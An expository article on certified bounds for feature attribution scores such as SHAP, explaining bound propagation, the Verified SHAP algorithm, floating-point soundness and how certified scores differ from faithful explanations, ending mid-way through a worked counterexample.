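# Certified Bounds on Feature Attributions and Faithfulness to the Model's Computation

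## What do a certified score and a faithful explanation each claim?

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining single outputs of machine-learning models. Each method gives every part of the input, or feature, a score for its importance to the output. A feature can be a pixel, an image patch, a word or a table column. People use these methods mostly on neural networks, because a network computes its output through a long chain of arithmetic that nobody can follow by reading the parameters.

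Most attribution scores for neural networks are estimates. Some now come with a certificate, which is a proved statement about a score, a map of scores, a prediction or a part of the network. The statement holds either with certainty or with a stated level of confidence. A certificate usually doesn't settle whether to believe an explanation, because users mostly want the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model did, and a proof about a score can be correct even when the explanation isn't faithful.

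### Scoring one image

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) examines a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The network outputs a score for each of the ten digits, and the paper explains the score it gave to "4" for a picture of a "2". The explanation divides the picture into an 8 by 8 grid and assigns a number to each of the 64 patches. The number is positive if the patch raised the score for "4" and negative if it lowered it. Shown as colours over the picture, the numbers form an attribution map.

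There are several ways to compute attributions. The simplest is the input gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one pixel changes very slightly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a colour value that rises from 232 to 233 while a "cat" score drops from 96.5% to 96.4%. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for all pixels.

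Occlusion covers one patch at a time and measures how much the score changes. It needs a new run of the network for every patch, and someone has to choose what covers the patch. Black, grey, pink and a guess from the surrounding pixels all work. Mucsányi and colleagues also consider pasting in part of a dog photograph, which changes the question from "what if this patch were missing?" to "why a cat rather than a dog?"

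Integrated Gradients scores each pixel by comparing the image with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. It averages the gradient of the model's output with respect to the pixel along a straight line from the baseline to the image, then multiplies that average by the change in the pixel's value. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline.

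SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's SHAP value is its average effect on the output over all the sets of other features that might already be present. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ features, the formula is

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

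where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is a weight. It gives each possible size of $S$ the same total share, $1/n$, and splits that share evenly among the sets of that size.

The difficulty sits in $v$. A network built for 64 patches cannot run on 20 of them, so something has to fill the other 44. The rule for this is the value function, and without one the formula has no value at all. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three common choices:

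- The single-reference rule fills absent features from one fixed baseline.
- The marginal rule averages the output over many references, usually drawn from the data, and ignores whether the fill suits the features that are present.
- The conditional rule averages only over data that agree with the features present.

The marginal and conditional rules give the same result only if the features are independent, and neighbouring patches of a photograph rarely are. Boetius and colleagues used a baseline of zeros for the digit and the marginal rule with 100 background samples for most of their tabular data.

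The choice of baseline affects which features receive credit. Suppose the digit is white on black and the baseline is black. A patch of empty background then looks the same whether it is "present" or "absent", so its SHAP value is exactly zero, whatever the network does with empty space. This is true even if the patch is a gap in the strokes that distinguishes one digit from another.

*Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Jia, Saowakon and colleagues, 2023) gives an even smaller example, with the model $x_1-x_2$ and the input (1, 0). With the baseline (−1, −1), the scores are 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. With the baseline (1, 1), they are 0 and 1, so the ranking flips. The model outputs zero at both baselines, so neither is obviously the better "neutral" input. The paper also proves that no attribution method can keep its ranking under every such change of baseline while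 also giving unused inputs a score of zero, adding up correctly over sums of models, and accounting for the whole output.

### Is the number right, and right about what?

A model with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, that outputs the larger of the two is small enough to check by hand. Let $a=3$ and $b=1$, with zero as the baseline. The four recipes give four different answers:

| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
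|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 0 |
| SHAP | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The SHAP value of $b$ is 0.5, the average of two changes in the output. Adding $b$ to nothing raises the output from 0 to 1, a change of 1. Adding $b$ when $a is already there leaves the output at 3, a change of 0. Each number in the table is the exact value of the quantity that its method defines.

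A bound is numerically sound if, under stated assumptions, it contains the exact value of the quantity it names. For example, "The SHAP value of $b$, with a zero baseline, lies between 0.4 and 0.6" is numerically sound. The digit's 64 patches give $2^{64}$ possible sets of patches, too many to try one by one. Boetius and colleagues instead get their bounds by bound propagation, which passes ranges of inputs through the network layer by layer to obtain guaranteed ranges of outputs. As in the toy case, the result is a lower limit, an upper limit, and a proof that the true score lies between them. The proof holds only for a specific network, image, output class, way of cutting up the image, and value function, because changing any of these changes the quantity being bounded.

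Output faithfulness is agreement between an attribution and the way the model's output responds when the input changes. The usual tests on images, insertion and deletion, add or remove pixels in order of their scores and record the output. In the toy model, deleting $b$ leaves the output at 3. The score of 0.5 therefore predicts the wrong response to that deletion, even though it is exactly correct as a SHAP value. The SHAP value also averages over the case where $a$ is already gone, and in that case $b$ does matter. A claim of output faithfulness must therefore specify the kind of change (a tiny nudge, the removal of one feature, or the removal of many), because a score can pass for one kind and fail for another.

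Internal faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and the internal computation that produced the original prediction. It needs a separate name because two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways. For example, the toy model can be built as network P, which computes $b+\max(0,\,a-b)$, or as network Q, which computes $a+\max(0,\,b-a)$. Both always output the larger input. At $a=3$, $b=1$, the hidden unit in P has the value 2 and the output is 1 + 2, whereas the hidden unit in Q is at zero and the 3 comes directly from $a$. Forcing the hidden unit to zero (an ablation) lowers P's output to 1 but leaves Q's output at 3.

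All four methods must give P and Q identical scores because the scores depend only on which outputs go with which inputs. Sarpong and Commey include this property, called implementation invariance, among the axioms they use to compare attribution methods. It is useful for understanding the input–output function. However, making these scores more precise won't help someone who wants to know how the network computes its outputs, because P and Q differ only in what happens between input and output.

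### Four things that get certified

Researchers have attached proofs to four rather different kinds of statement, and "certified explanation" can refer to any of them.

| What the certificate covers | What the proof establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The score's value | A feature's exact score lies between stated limits, for a fixed value function and baseline | Whether that score is the one the user needed |
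| The map's stability | Certain pixels keep their label, "important" or "unimportant", under every input change smaller than a certified radius | Whether the labels were right in the first place |
| The prediction given selected features | The predicted class stays the same for every allowed value of the remaining features | Whether the network relied on the selected features |
| A circuit's agreement with the network | A subgraph of the network gives the same output as the whole, or nearly the same, on a stated set of inputs | Whether the whole network reaches its output in the same way |

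The digit example belongs in the top row. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) give the most fine-grained certificate for the stability of a map in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*. They reduce an attribution map to two labels, "important" for the pixels with the highest scores and "unimportant" for the rest. Then they make many copies of the image with random noise added, recompute the map for each copy and count how often each pixel gets each label. If one label wins by a large enough margin, the pixel gets a guarantee; otherwise the procedure abstains. The guarantee covers only the majority label, not the sizes of the original scores. It holds with a chosen level of confidence rather than with certainty, because the count comes from a finite sample. Anani and colleagues don't present stability as proof of faithfulness, which they measure separately by removing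 the pixels certified as important and recording the drop in the model's confidence.

### Other meanings of "sound"

"Sound" is ambiguous in this literature. In program verification, where the bounding techniques come from, a sound method never proves anything false, and numerical soundness applies that idea to a score. Other authors use "sound" for properties that a correct bound does not guarantee.

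*A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines soundness as the degree to which the features with positive scores are truly predictive. It is the attribution on predictive features divided by the total attribution. If three patches have scores of 5, 3 and 2, and only the patch with the 2 carries no predictive information, soundness is 0.8. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the truly predictive features are unknown, since identifying them would take a complete understanding of the model. They estimate soundness by adding features in order of score and treating those that barely raise accuracy as non-predictive. SHAP values that have been proven accurate can still score worse on this measure than a rough heuristic.

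Jia and colleagues define a sound explanation differently, as a set of information from inside the system that is enough to causally determine the output. For example, a cancer-risk system might use one model to turn a patient's records into a few findings, such as "abdominal pain", and another to compute the risk from those findings alone. The findings are a sound explanation because the second model receives nothing else. They can still be false, since the patient may have had no abdominal pain, and Jia and colleagues explicitly leave faithfulness in this sense aside. In their own study, they cut a pancreatic cancer model from 5,427 inputs to 83, which lowered its performance slightly (from 0.834 to 0.826 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The list of 83 inputs counts as sound because the retrained model receives nothing more, and it assigns no scores to them. By the same definition, "$a$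 is 3 and $b$ is 1" is a sound explanation of the toy model.

Mucsányi and colleagues treat soundness, faithfulness and correctness as a single property, which an explanation has when it names the true cause of a prediction. They also warn that although a gradient is a true rate of change, it is not necessarily a true account of why the network made its prediction.

### Faithfulness, informal and formal

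The definition of faithfulness closest to ordinary usage is informal. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. To show the difference, they imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users of this tool would get better at knowing when to trust the model, although every highlight is false by design. So neither human approval nor better human performance is evidence of faithfulness.

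Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's "reasoning process" is and find no agreed answer. They find that existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they describe without endorsing.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Networks P and Q are a counterexample, at least if reasoning includes the intermediate steps. The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation that changes substantially between near-identical images with the same prediction is unfaithful, and a stability certificate rules out such changes within its radius. The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Deletion tests rely on this assumption, but it fails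 in the toy model, where the contribution of $b$ depends entirely on whether $a$ is present.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be judged by degree. An explanation is simpler than the thing it explains, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it is unfaithful. They would rather know for which models, tasks or regions of the input space an explanation is faithful enough to use, but they leave open how to measure that.

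*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) gives exact definitions for a narrower case, differentiable classifiers (those smooth enough to have a gradient) with continuous inputs. It first rejects a common proxy for faithfulness, which is how accurately a simple substitute model reproduces the original's outputs. Suppose a credit model has learnt to give everyone in some ethnic group a low score, and most people in that group have low incomes. A substitute that uses only income may reproduce the outputs very well, but it will make the biased model look unbiased.

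Their own definitions concern small changes to the input. An attribution is *qualitatively* faithful if a positive score means that the output rises when the feature rises a little, and a negative score that it falls. It is *quantitatively* faithful if the size of the change is right too. Write $C(x)$ for the classifier's output at input $x$, $s_i$ for the score of feature $i$ and $h_i$ for a small change in that feature. The requirement is

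$$C(x+h)=C(x)+\sum_i h_i s_i+e(h)$$

where the error $e(h)$ must shrink faster than $h$ itself. Only one attribution method meets this condition, the input gradient. The proof is short, since the condition is the textbook definition of a derivative and a function has at most one derivative at a point.

The guarantee is local, and for many models it can only be local. Potyka and colleagues give a one-feature classifier whose output is about 0.56 at −0.5, falls to 0.5 at 0 and rises to about 0.73 at 1. Moving the feature from −0.5 to 0 lowers the output but moving it from −0.5 to 1 raises it, so no single sign for the feature at −0.5 is right for both moves.

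This definition is more precise than the informal one because it leaves out the reasoning process. It defines output faithfulness for very small changes. At $a=3$, $b=1$, networks P and Q both have the gradient (1, 0), which is perfectly faithful to each of them under this definition even though their hidden units do different things. Potyka and colleagues also concede that one could quantify a feature's impact in other ways. Someone who cares about what happens when a whole patch disappears has no strong reason to accept a criterion based on infinitesimal changes.

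Their experiment shows that this choice can greatly affect the results. They trained logistic regression models, whose weights give the true direction and order of the features' effects, on three datasets, and compared the ranking of the weights with the ranking of each method's scores. Gradients had a rank correlation of 1.000 with the weights on every dataset. LIME, which fits a small linear model around the input, had correlations of at least 0.976, while SHAP's were 0.166, −0.073 and 0.272.

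Potyka and colleagues take this as a sign that SHAP can be highly misleading on continuous data. That is a fair warning to anyone who reads SHAP values as sensitivities, but the experiment does not show that the SHAP values were miscalculated. In logistic regression with a single baseline, the sign of an exact SHAP value depends on the weight multiplied by the feature's difference from its baseline. A feature with a positive weight and a below-baseline value therefore gets a negative score, which is correct by the SHAP definition. Averaged over a test set in which features fall on both sides of the baseline, even exact SHAP values would be expected to give a correlation near zero. Potyka and colleagues used a sampling-based estimator, so estimation error may also contribute, but the published correlations don't show how much. A certificate on the score's value would remove the estimation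 error but not the rest of the mismatch.

The theory also assumes continuous data, but Potyka and colleagues count integer pixel values as discrete. They blame this discreteness for the noisy gradient maps that made the method unpopular in computer vision. By their account, then, the theorem that singles out the gradient does not carry over directly to image classifiers, and most certified maps are for image classifiers.

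## How is the exact value of an attribution score bounded?

A proof about the SHAP value of one patch in the digit example has to cover $2^{63}$ sets of other patches, so it must handle many sets at once. The methods for this come from neural network verification, which tries to prove statements about a network's output for every input in some region. Researchers mostly use it to prove that small changes to an image cannot change its predicted class. Boetius and colleagues applied the same technique to SHAP values in an algorithm they call Verified SHAP.

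### Passing ranges through a network

The technique is bound propagation, and it needs a rule for each kind of layer. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant. To find the largest possible result, pair the positive weights with the inputs' upper limits and the negative weights with their lower limits. The smallest result comes from the opposite pairing:

$$\underline z=W^{+}\underline x+W^{-}\overline x+b,\qquad \overline z=W^{+}\overline x+W^{-}\underline x+b$$

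Here $W^{+}$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^{-}$ only the negative ones, while underlines and overlines mark lower and upper limits. Many networks then apply the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. ReLU never decreases as $z$ grows, so applying it to both limits gives the new limits. Interval bound propagation repeats these steps up to the last layer. It takes little compute and its result always contains the true range, but is often far too wide.

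The network $y=x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, which is network Q from the previous section with its inputs renamed, outputs the larger of its two inputs. If $x_2$ is 1 and $x_1$ lies anywhere between 0 and 2, the true range of $y$ is [1, 2]. Interval arithmetic puts $x_2-x_1$ in [−1, 1] and the ReLU in [0, 1], and adding $x_1$ gives the range [0, 3] for $y$. An output of 3 would need $x_1$ to be 2 in the first term and 0 inside the ReLU, but interval arithmetic can't rule that out because it bounds the two terms separately.

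Linear bound propagation carries linear functions of the input through the calculation instead of bare numbers, so terms in $x_1$ can cancel. The ReLU is not linear because it has a kink at zero, so if its argument $z$ can have either sign, the method encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. For $z$ in [−1, 1], one valid upper line is $(z+1)/2$, and both 0 and $z$ are valid lower lines. With $z=1-x_1$, the upper line gives $y\le 1+x_1/2$, which is at most 2, and the lower line $z$ gives $y\ge x_1+(1-x_1)=1$. These limits match the true range of $y$. The lower line 0 gives only $y\ge x_1$, and so a lower limit of 0.

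CROWN is the best-known method of this kind. A variant called α-CROWN searches for good lower lines, which takes longer. Verified SHAP mostly uses CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation because it uses plain intervals for the hidden layers and linear functions only for the output.

### From sets of features to ranges

Bound propagation takes ranges of numbers as input, so Boetius and colleagues represent the feature sets used by SHAP as numbers. They give each feature a mask $m_j$, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The network receives $m_jx_j+(1-m_j)z_j$, where $x_j$ is the feature's actual value and $z_j$ is its baseline value. Until the algorithm fixes a feature as present or absent, the feature's mask may take any value from 0 to 1. For example, a mask of 0.5 turns a white patch grey if the baseline is black.

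SHAP values don't depend on grey patches, but the proof is still valid because limits that hold for every shade also hold for the two extremes. Including the grey shades could make the limits wider than necessary, so Boetius and colleagues measured the effect on three small tabular datasets. The effect was marginal, and bound propagation itself caused nearly all the looseness.

The SHAP formula averages the marginal contribution $\Delta_i(S)=v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, the change in output when feature $i$ joins the set $S$. Verified SHAP groups the sets into branches. In each branch some features are definitely in, some are definitely out and the rest are undecided. Bound propagation gives a lower and an upper limit on $\Delta_i$ for all sets in the branch. Multiplying these limits by the branch's total weight $\Lambda_B$ and adding over branches gives

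$$\sum_B \Lambda_B\,\underline{\Delta}_{i,B}\;\le\;\varphi_i\;\le\;\sum_B \Lambda_B\,\overline{\Delta}_{i,B}$$

This would be useless if finding $\Lambda_B$ meant adding up the weights of all the sets in the branch. Fortunately there is a closed formula. For a branch with $s$ decided features, of which $r$ are in,

$$\Lambda_B=\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}$$

Boetius and colleagues prove this with an integral, but a shorter argument uses a random ordering of all the features. The SHAP weight of a set $S$ is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$. The weight of a branch is therefore the probability that its $r$ included features all come before $i$ and its $s-r$ excluded features all come after it. The positions of the undecided features don't affect this probability. Feature $i$ and the $s$ decided features have $(s+1)!$ possible orders, and $r!\,(s-r)!$ of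 them qualify, so the weight is $r!\,(s-r)!/(s+1)!$.

The algorithm starts with a single branch of weight 1, in which all features except the one being scored are undecided. If the resulting bound is too wide, the algorithm splits a branch in two, including an undecided feature in one and excluding it from the other. By default, it picks the branches that add most to the gap between the upper and lower limits, and then the feature along which the contribution could change fastest. The bound is valid after every split, so the user can stop at any point.

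### A worked example

Take the network $y=x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ again, with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0).

To bound the score of feature 1, we leave feature 2 undecided, so $x_2$ can take any value in [0, 1]. With feature 1 present, $x_1$ is 2 and $x_2-x_1$ is always negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and $y$ is 2. With feature 1 absent, $y$ equals $x_2$ and lies in [0, 1]. The contribution of feature 1 is therefore between 2 − 1 and 2 − 0, which gives a first bound of [1, 2].

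A single split on feature 2 is enough to find the exact SHAP value of feature 1. Feature 1 contributes 2 − 0 = 2 when feature 2 is out and 2 − 1 = 1 when it is in. Each branch has weight ½, so the SHAP value is 1.5.

Plain intervals give a loose bound on the score of feature 2. With feature 1 undecided, $x_1$ lies in [0, 2]. If feature 2 is present, the interval for $y$ is [0, 3], as computed earlier. If it is absent, $y$ equals $x_1$ and lies in [0, 2]. Subtracting the intervals gives [0 − 2, 3 − 0], or [−2, 3], which leaves the sign of the score undetermined. Linear bounds are much tighter here because the $x_1$ terms largely cancel in the subtraction. With feature 2 present, $y$ lies between $x_1$ and $1+x_1/2$, and with it absent, $y$ is $x_1$. The contribution is therefore between 0 and $1-x_1/2$, and so between 0 and 1. (The lower line 0 is the better choice for this calculation, although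 the line $z$ was better for bounding $y$ itself.) After one split on feature 1, the contributions are 1 and 0, and the SHAP value is their average, 0.5.

| | First bound, plain intervals | First bound, linear | After one split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | 1.5 |
| Feature 2 | [−2, 3] | [0, 1] | 0.5 |

The two scores add up to 2, the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline. Unlike the scores, the first bounds depend on how the network is wired.

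The limits for a branch meet only if the feature's contribution is constant across it. In the first branch for feature 1, the contribution is $2-x_2$, which is linear but not constant, so the bound is still [1, 2]. Boetius and colleagues prove that the algorithm finishes immediately for a linear model, because each feature's contribution is then the same for every set. They add that an equivalent argument applies whenever the contribution is linear within each branch, but feature 1 is a counterexample. This small gap in the reasoning doesn't affect the soundness of the bounds, but some networks need more splitting than the remark suggests.

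To avoid repeating a lot of work for each feature, the implementation splits the collection of all feature sets once and bounds the value function $v$ on each branch instead of the contributions. It then computes bounds on every SHAP value from the same branches. This shared version starts with looser bounds than separate runs would. In the example, plain intervals initially put $v$ in [0, 3], so both scores start at [−3, 3].

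However, it catches up quickly. After a split on feature 1, $v$ is exactly 2 for sets that include the feature and between 0 and 1 for sets that don't. The two scores now lie in [1, 2] and [−0.5, 0.5]. Splitting only the second branch again, on feature 2, makes both scores exact. Three branches then cover all four sets, because the branch that includes feature 1 never needed another split. The algorithm prunes such branches by keeping their contribution to the total and removing them from memory. Pruning saves only one of the four sets here, but with 64 patches a single early prune can save trillions.

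The procedure always ends. In the worst case, it continues until each branch holds a single set. The input is then a single point, so bound propagation returns the network's exact output. This takes $2^{n-1}$ branches for one feature out of $n$. Probably no algorithm can avoid exponential growth on every network, because computing exact SHAP values is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. In practice, the running time depends on how early the limits meet.

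### How far Verified SHAP gets

For the picture of a "2" and the score for "4", the bounds met early, giving all 64 exact SHAP values in 34 seconds. A recognisable pattern was already visible in the bounds after 25 seconds. The run took 512 rounds. With the paper's batch size of 4,096, that is at most about two million splits, compared with more than $10^{19}$ sets of patches.

Boetius and colleagues say the algorithm was fast because the value function was constant across many sets, as in the toy example. The algorithm pruned every branch because its upper and lower limits had met, before narrowing it to a single set. The zero baseline must account for some of this, because masking an all-black patch doesn't change the input and adds no real work. The paper doesn't separate this effect from the network's behaviour. The 34-second runtime is for one image and one class on a small convolutional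 network, so it is weak evidence of how long a photograph would take.

The tabular experiments show the limits more clearly. Boetius and colleagues trained fully connected networks on standard datasets and explained ten test cases for each, using 100 background samples. They compared Verified SHAP with ExactSHAP, an optimised program that goes through every set. The table shows median times in seconds. "Within 10%" means each score is known to within ±10% of the network's output, and a dash means the method ran out of memory or reached the 600-second limit.

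| Dataset | Features | ExactSHAP | Verified SHAP, within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German | 20 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Default | 23 | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel | 27 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
| BreastCancer | 30 | – | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 | – | – |
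| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 | – | – |

Plain enumeration is faster than Verified SHAP up to $2^{20}$ sets, then runs out of memory. Verified SHAP computes exact values at $2^{25}$ sets and the 10% bounds at $2^{60}$.

The Sonar result is of limited use for ranking features. SHAP values add up to the difference between the output and its average over the background samples. If that difference is about as large as the output and 60 features share it, the typical score is under 2% of the output. An interval of plus or minus 10% may then identify a few dominant features, but it cannot determine the sign of most of the others. In a separate test on a single Sonar case, the algorithm narrowed the half-width to 1.13% within 400 seconds, which is closer to what a ranking needs. The type of bound propagation mattered a lot in that test, since the half-width was still 28.77% with plain intervals.

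The algorithm found no tight bounds on three further datasets (HepatitisC, LungCancer and Online News). They have 28, 56 and 58 features, fewer than Sonar, so the number of features doesn't explain the failures. The networks trained on them have the lowest test accuracies of the tabular classifiers, at 25%, 57% and 66%. The paper doesn't discuss this, and three cases are weak evidence, but a network that fits its data badly may well have a more irregular output function than one that has learnt a simple rule.

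On the Mushroom data, the running time grew only linearly with the number of parameters, across networks of one to 32,768 hidden neurons, though most of those networks performed identically and so probably computed similar functions. Changing the activation function had a larger effect. Exact values took 25 seconds with ReLU and 670 seconds with tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that bound propagation can only approximate. Users can spot a case that will take too long early on, because the width of the first bounds correlated strongly with the number of branches the algorithm went on to need (0.956 on logarithmic scales).

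Most people use an estimator such as KernelSHAP, which runs the model on a sample of feature sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. Boetius and colleagues ran KernelSHAP and a newer estimator, TreeMSR, with as many samples as the graphics card could hold. Neither matched the accuracy of Verified SHAP on the three largest datasets with known exact values. They repeated each run 100 times to see how much the estimates varied. The 100 KernelSHAP runs took 346 seconds on Mushroom, 123 on Default and 351 on Auto, while computing the exact values took 25, 133 and 316 seconds.

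That comparison somewhat understates the estimators' usefulness, since a single KernelSHAP run takes only a few seconds and many users would accept its error. The more lasting benefit of exact values may be that researchers can use them to measure estimators' errors. Until now, researchers have tested estimators on toy networks or on tree models, where exact values are quick to compute. Measured against the new exact values, LeverageSHAP, which chooses its sample of sets more carefully, had lower errors than KernelSHAP, as it does in smaller problems. TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely across datasets, which its published results on tree models had not shown.

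### Weaker assurances

Several other methods attach an interval or an error figure to an attribution score. They are usually cheaper, and they guarantee less.

A sampling interval comes from measuring a feature's contribution to randomly drawn sets and averaging the results. If every contribution lies in a range of width $R$, then by Hoeffding's inequality the average of $N$ draws misses the true SHAP value by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2Nt^2/R^2}$. In the toy network, feature 2 contributes either 0 or 1, so $R = 1$ and an interval of plus or minus 0.05 with 95% confidence needs 738 draws. An interval ten times narrower needs a hundred times as many.

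Proving the range of contributions, $R$, for a neural network itself requires bound propagation. In practice, people often estimate the spread from the sample instead, which can give a badly wrong interval. If a patch matters in only one draw in a thousand, a sample of 100 draws will miss that case about 90% of the time, and the calculated interval will then contain only zero.

Conformal intervals use a different source of randomness. A practitioner computes a fast estimate and a trusted reference score for each input in a calibration set, and records how far apart they are. With 99 calibration inputs, the 90th smallest error becomes the half-width of the interval around the next input's fast estimate. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, the interval contains its reference score with a probability of at least 90%. This probability is an average over calibration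 sets and new inputs, so the interval for one unusual image may be almost certain to fail without the method revealing it. The guarantee also covers only the reference score. If the reference scores came from a long run of KernelSHAP, the interval does not account for KernelSHAP's own error relative to the true SHAP value.

Integrated Gradients has a numerical error because software approximates the average gradient along the path with a finite number of steps. The usual check is to add up the scores and compare the total with the difference in output between the input and the baseline. A mismatch reveals an error, but individual scores can be wrong even when the totals match. Take the function $x_1^2-x_2^2$ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The exact scores are 1 and −1, but a calculation with a single step that uses the gradient at the input gives 2 and −2. Both pairs add up to zero,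 which equals the difference in output, so the check passes even though each calculated score is twice its exact value. A certificate would need bounds on the gradient along the whole path.

In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) use such limits in training to stop a network from relying on features that a person has marked as irrelevant, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. Their training objective penalises the largest gradient on the marked features over all small changes to those features. Finding that maximum exactly is intractable, so they offer three substitutes. Two of them, random sampling and a gradient-based search, can underestimate the maximum. The third computes an upper bound by convex relaxation, which replaces the hard problem with an easier one whose maximum is never smaller than the true one.

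If the gradient on the marked features has length at most $\delta$ throughout a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the input, then changing those features within the ball moves the output by at most $\delta\varepsilon$. This bounds the model's sensitivity near the input, but it does not bound the SHAP value. In the toy network at (2, 1), if both inputs vary by up to 0.4, $x_2-x_1$ stays negative, so the ReLU stays at zero and the gradient for feature 2 is provably zero throughout. Its SHAP value is still 0.5, because the baseline lies outside that region.

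### What rounding does to the word "proved"

The proofs behind Verified SHAP assume exact arithmetic, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. For example, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$, worked from left to right, gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Reordering the terms can also change the answer, and graphics cards often reorder sums.

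Rounding can therefore invalidate a certificate in two ways. It can introduce errors into the verifier's calculation, which careful software prevents by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. It also makes the program that produces predictions compute a slightly different function from the formula in the proof. Boetius and colleagues don't analyze either effect. The existing evidence concerns robustness certificates, which state that no image within a certain distance of a given image gets a different class, but those certificates rest on the same kinds of bounds.

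Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such certificates can be false in practice. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which is designed to prove or disprove every claim. They darkened test images until MIPVerify only just certified them, then searched within the certified distance for an image that the running network classified differently. They tested 64 images with five ways of computing the same network in the PyTorch software library, and found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

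CROWN was more reliable in this test because its bounds are looser. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false certificate that the search could refute. Jia and Rinard had to design the network themselves to get a false certificate from CROWN.

This is partly reassuring, since Verified SHAP relies on a relative of CROWN. But the protection came from slack in the bounds, and Verified SHAP removes slack with every split. Once the lower and upper limits meet at 1.5, any rounding error can make the result wrong. The "exact" values in the experiments are best read as exact up to rounding. An interval such as [1.49, 1.51] is in one respect a safer claim, because it leaves some room for rounding error.

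Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that bounding the ideal network is a different task from bounding the deployed one. They prove that interval arithmetic can be correct for the ideal network but miss an output of the deployed network if the latter adds its numbers in a different order. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the computing environment, including one that classified 98.11% of test digits correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. None of the ten verifier set-ups they tested, including three versions of β-CROWN, covered all the possible behaviours.

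Those networks were designed to be malicious, and the results for ordinary ones are more encouraging. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions and bounds how fast the network's output can change. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray's search found no false certificate for any test image at the standard distances. False certificates did exist at distances between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, which are far too small to matter in practice. When he altered the weights to amplify rounding, the search refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates for ordinary test images on the three models, at the standard distances. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before.

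Murray's remedy is to prove a separate bound on how far the floating-point output can deviate from the ideal one, and to require that much extra margin before issuing a certificate. The same idea would work for SHAP values. If rounding changes the output by at most $\eta$ for every masked input, it changes each marginal contribution by at most $2\eta$. Because the SHAP weights sum to 1, the SHAP value also changes by at most $2\eta$. Widening the interval by $2\eta$ on each side would therefore make it valid for the deployed network, provided that the verifier's own arithmetic also accounts for rounding. This would probably make no visible difference to the attribution map of a normally trained network, but $\eta$ could be large for a network from someone with a reason to hide its behaviour, and a proof about the ideal network does not show whether it is.

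## Can an exact score mislead about which features matter?

A SHAP value can be exactly right, with no rounding error at all, and still be zero for the only feature that could change the prediction. A model with two yes-or-no features is enough to show this:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table belongs to a family that Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) constructed in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. The output is 1 whenever $x_1$ is 1, so it can change only if $x_1$ changes.

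Let the value function average the output over all inputs that agree with the features present, with the four inputs equally likely. With no features present, the average is (4 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. With only feature 1 present it is 1, with only feature 2 it is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and with both it is 1. Each feature can join either the empty set or the other feature, and each case has weight ½:

$$\varphi_1=\tfrac12(1-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0,\qquad \varphi_2=\tfrac12(0.5-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=-0.5$$

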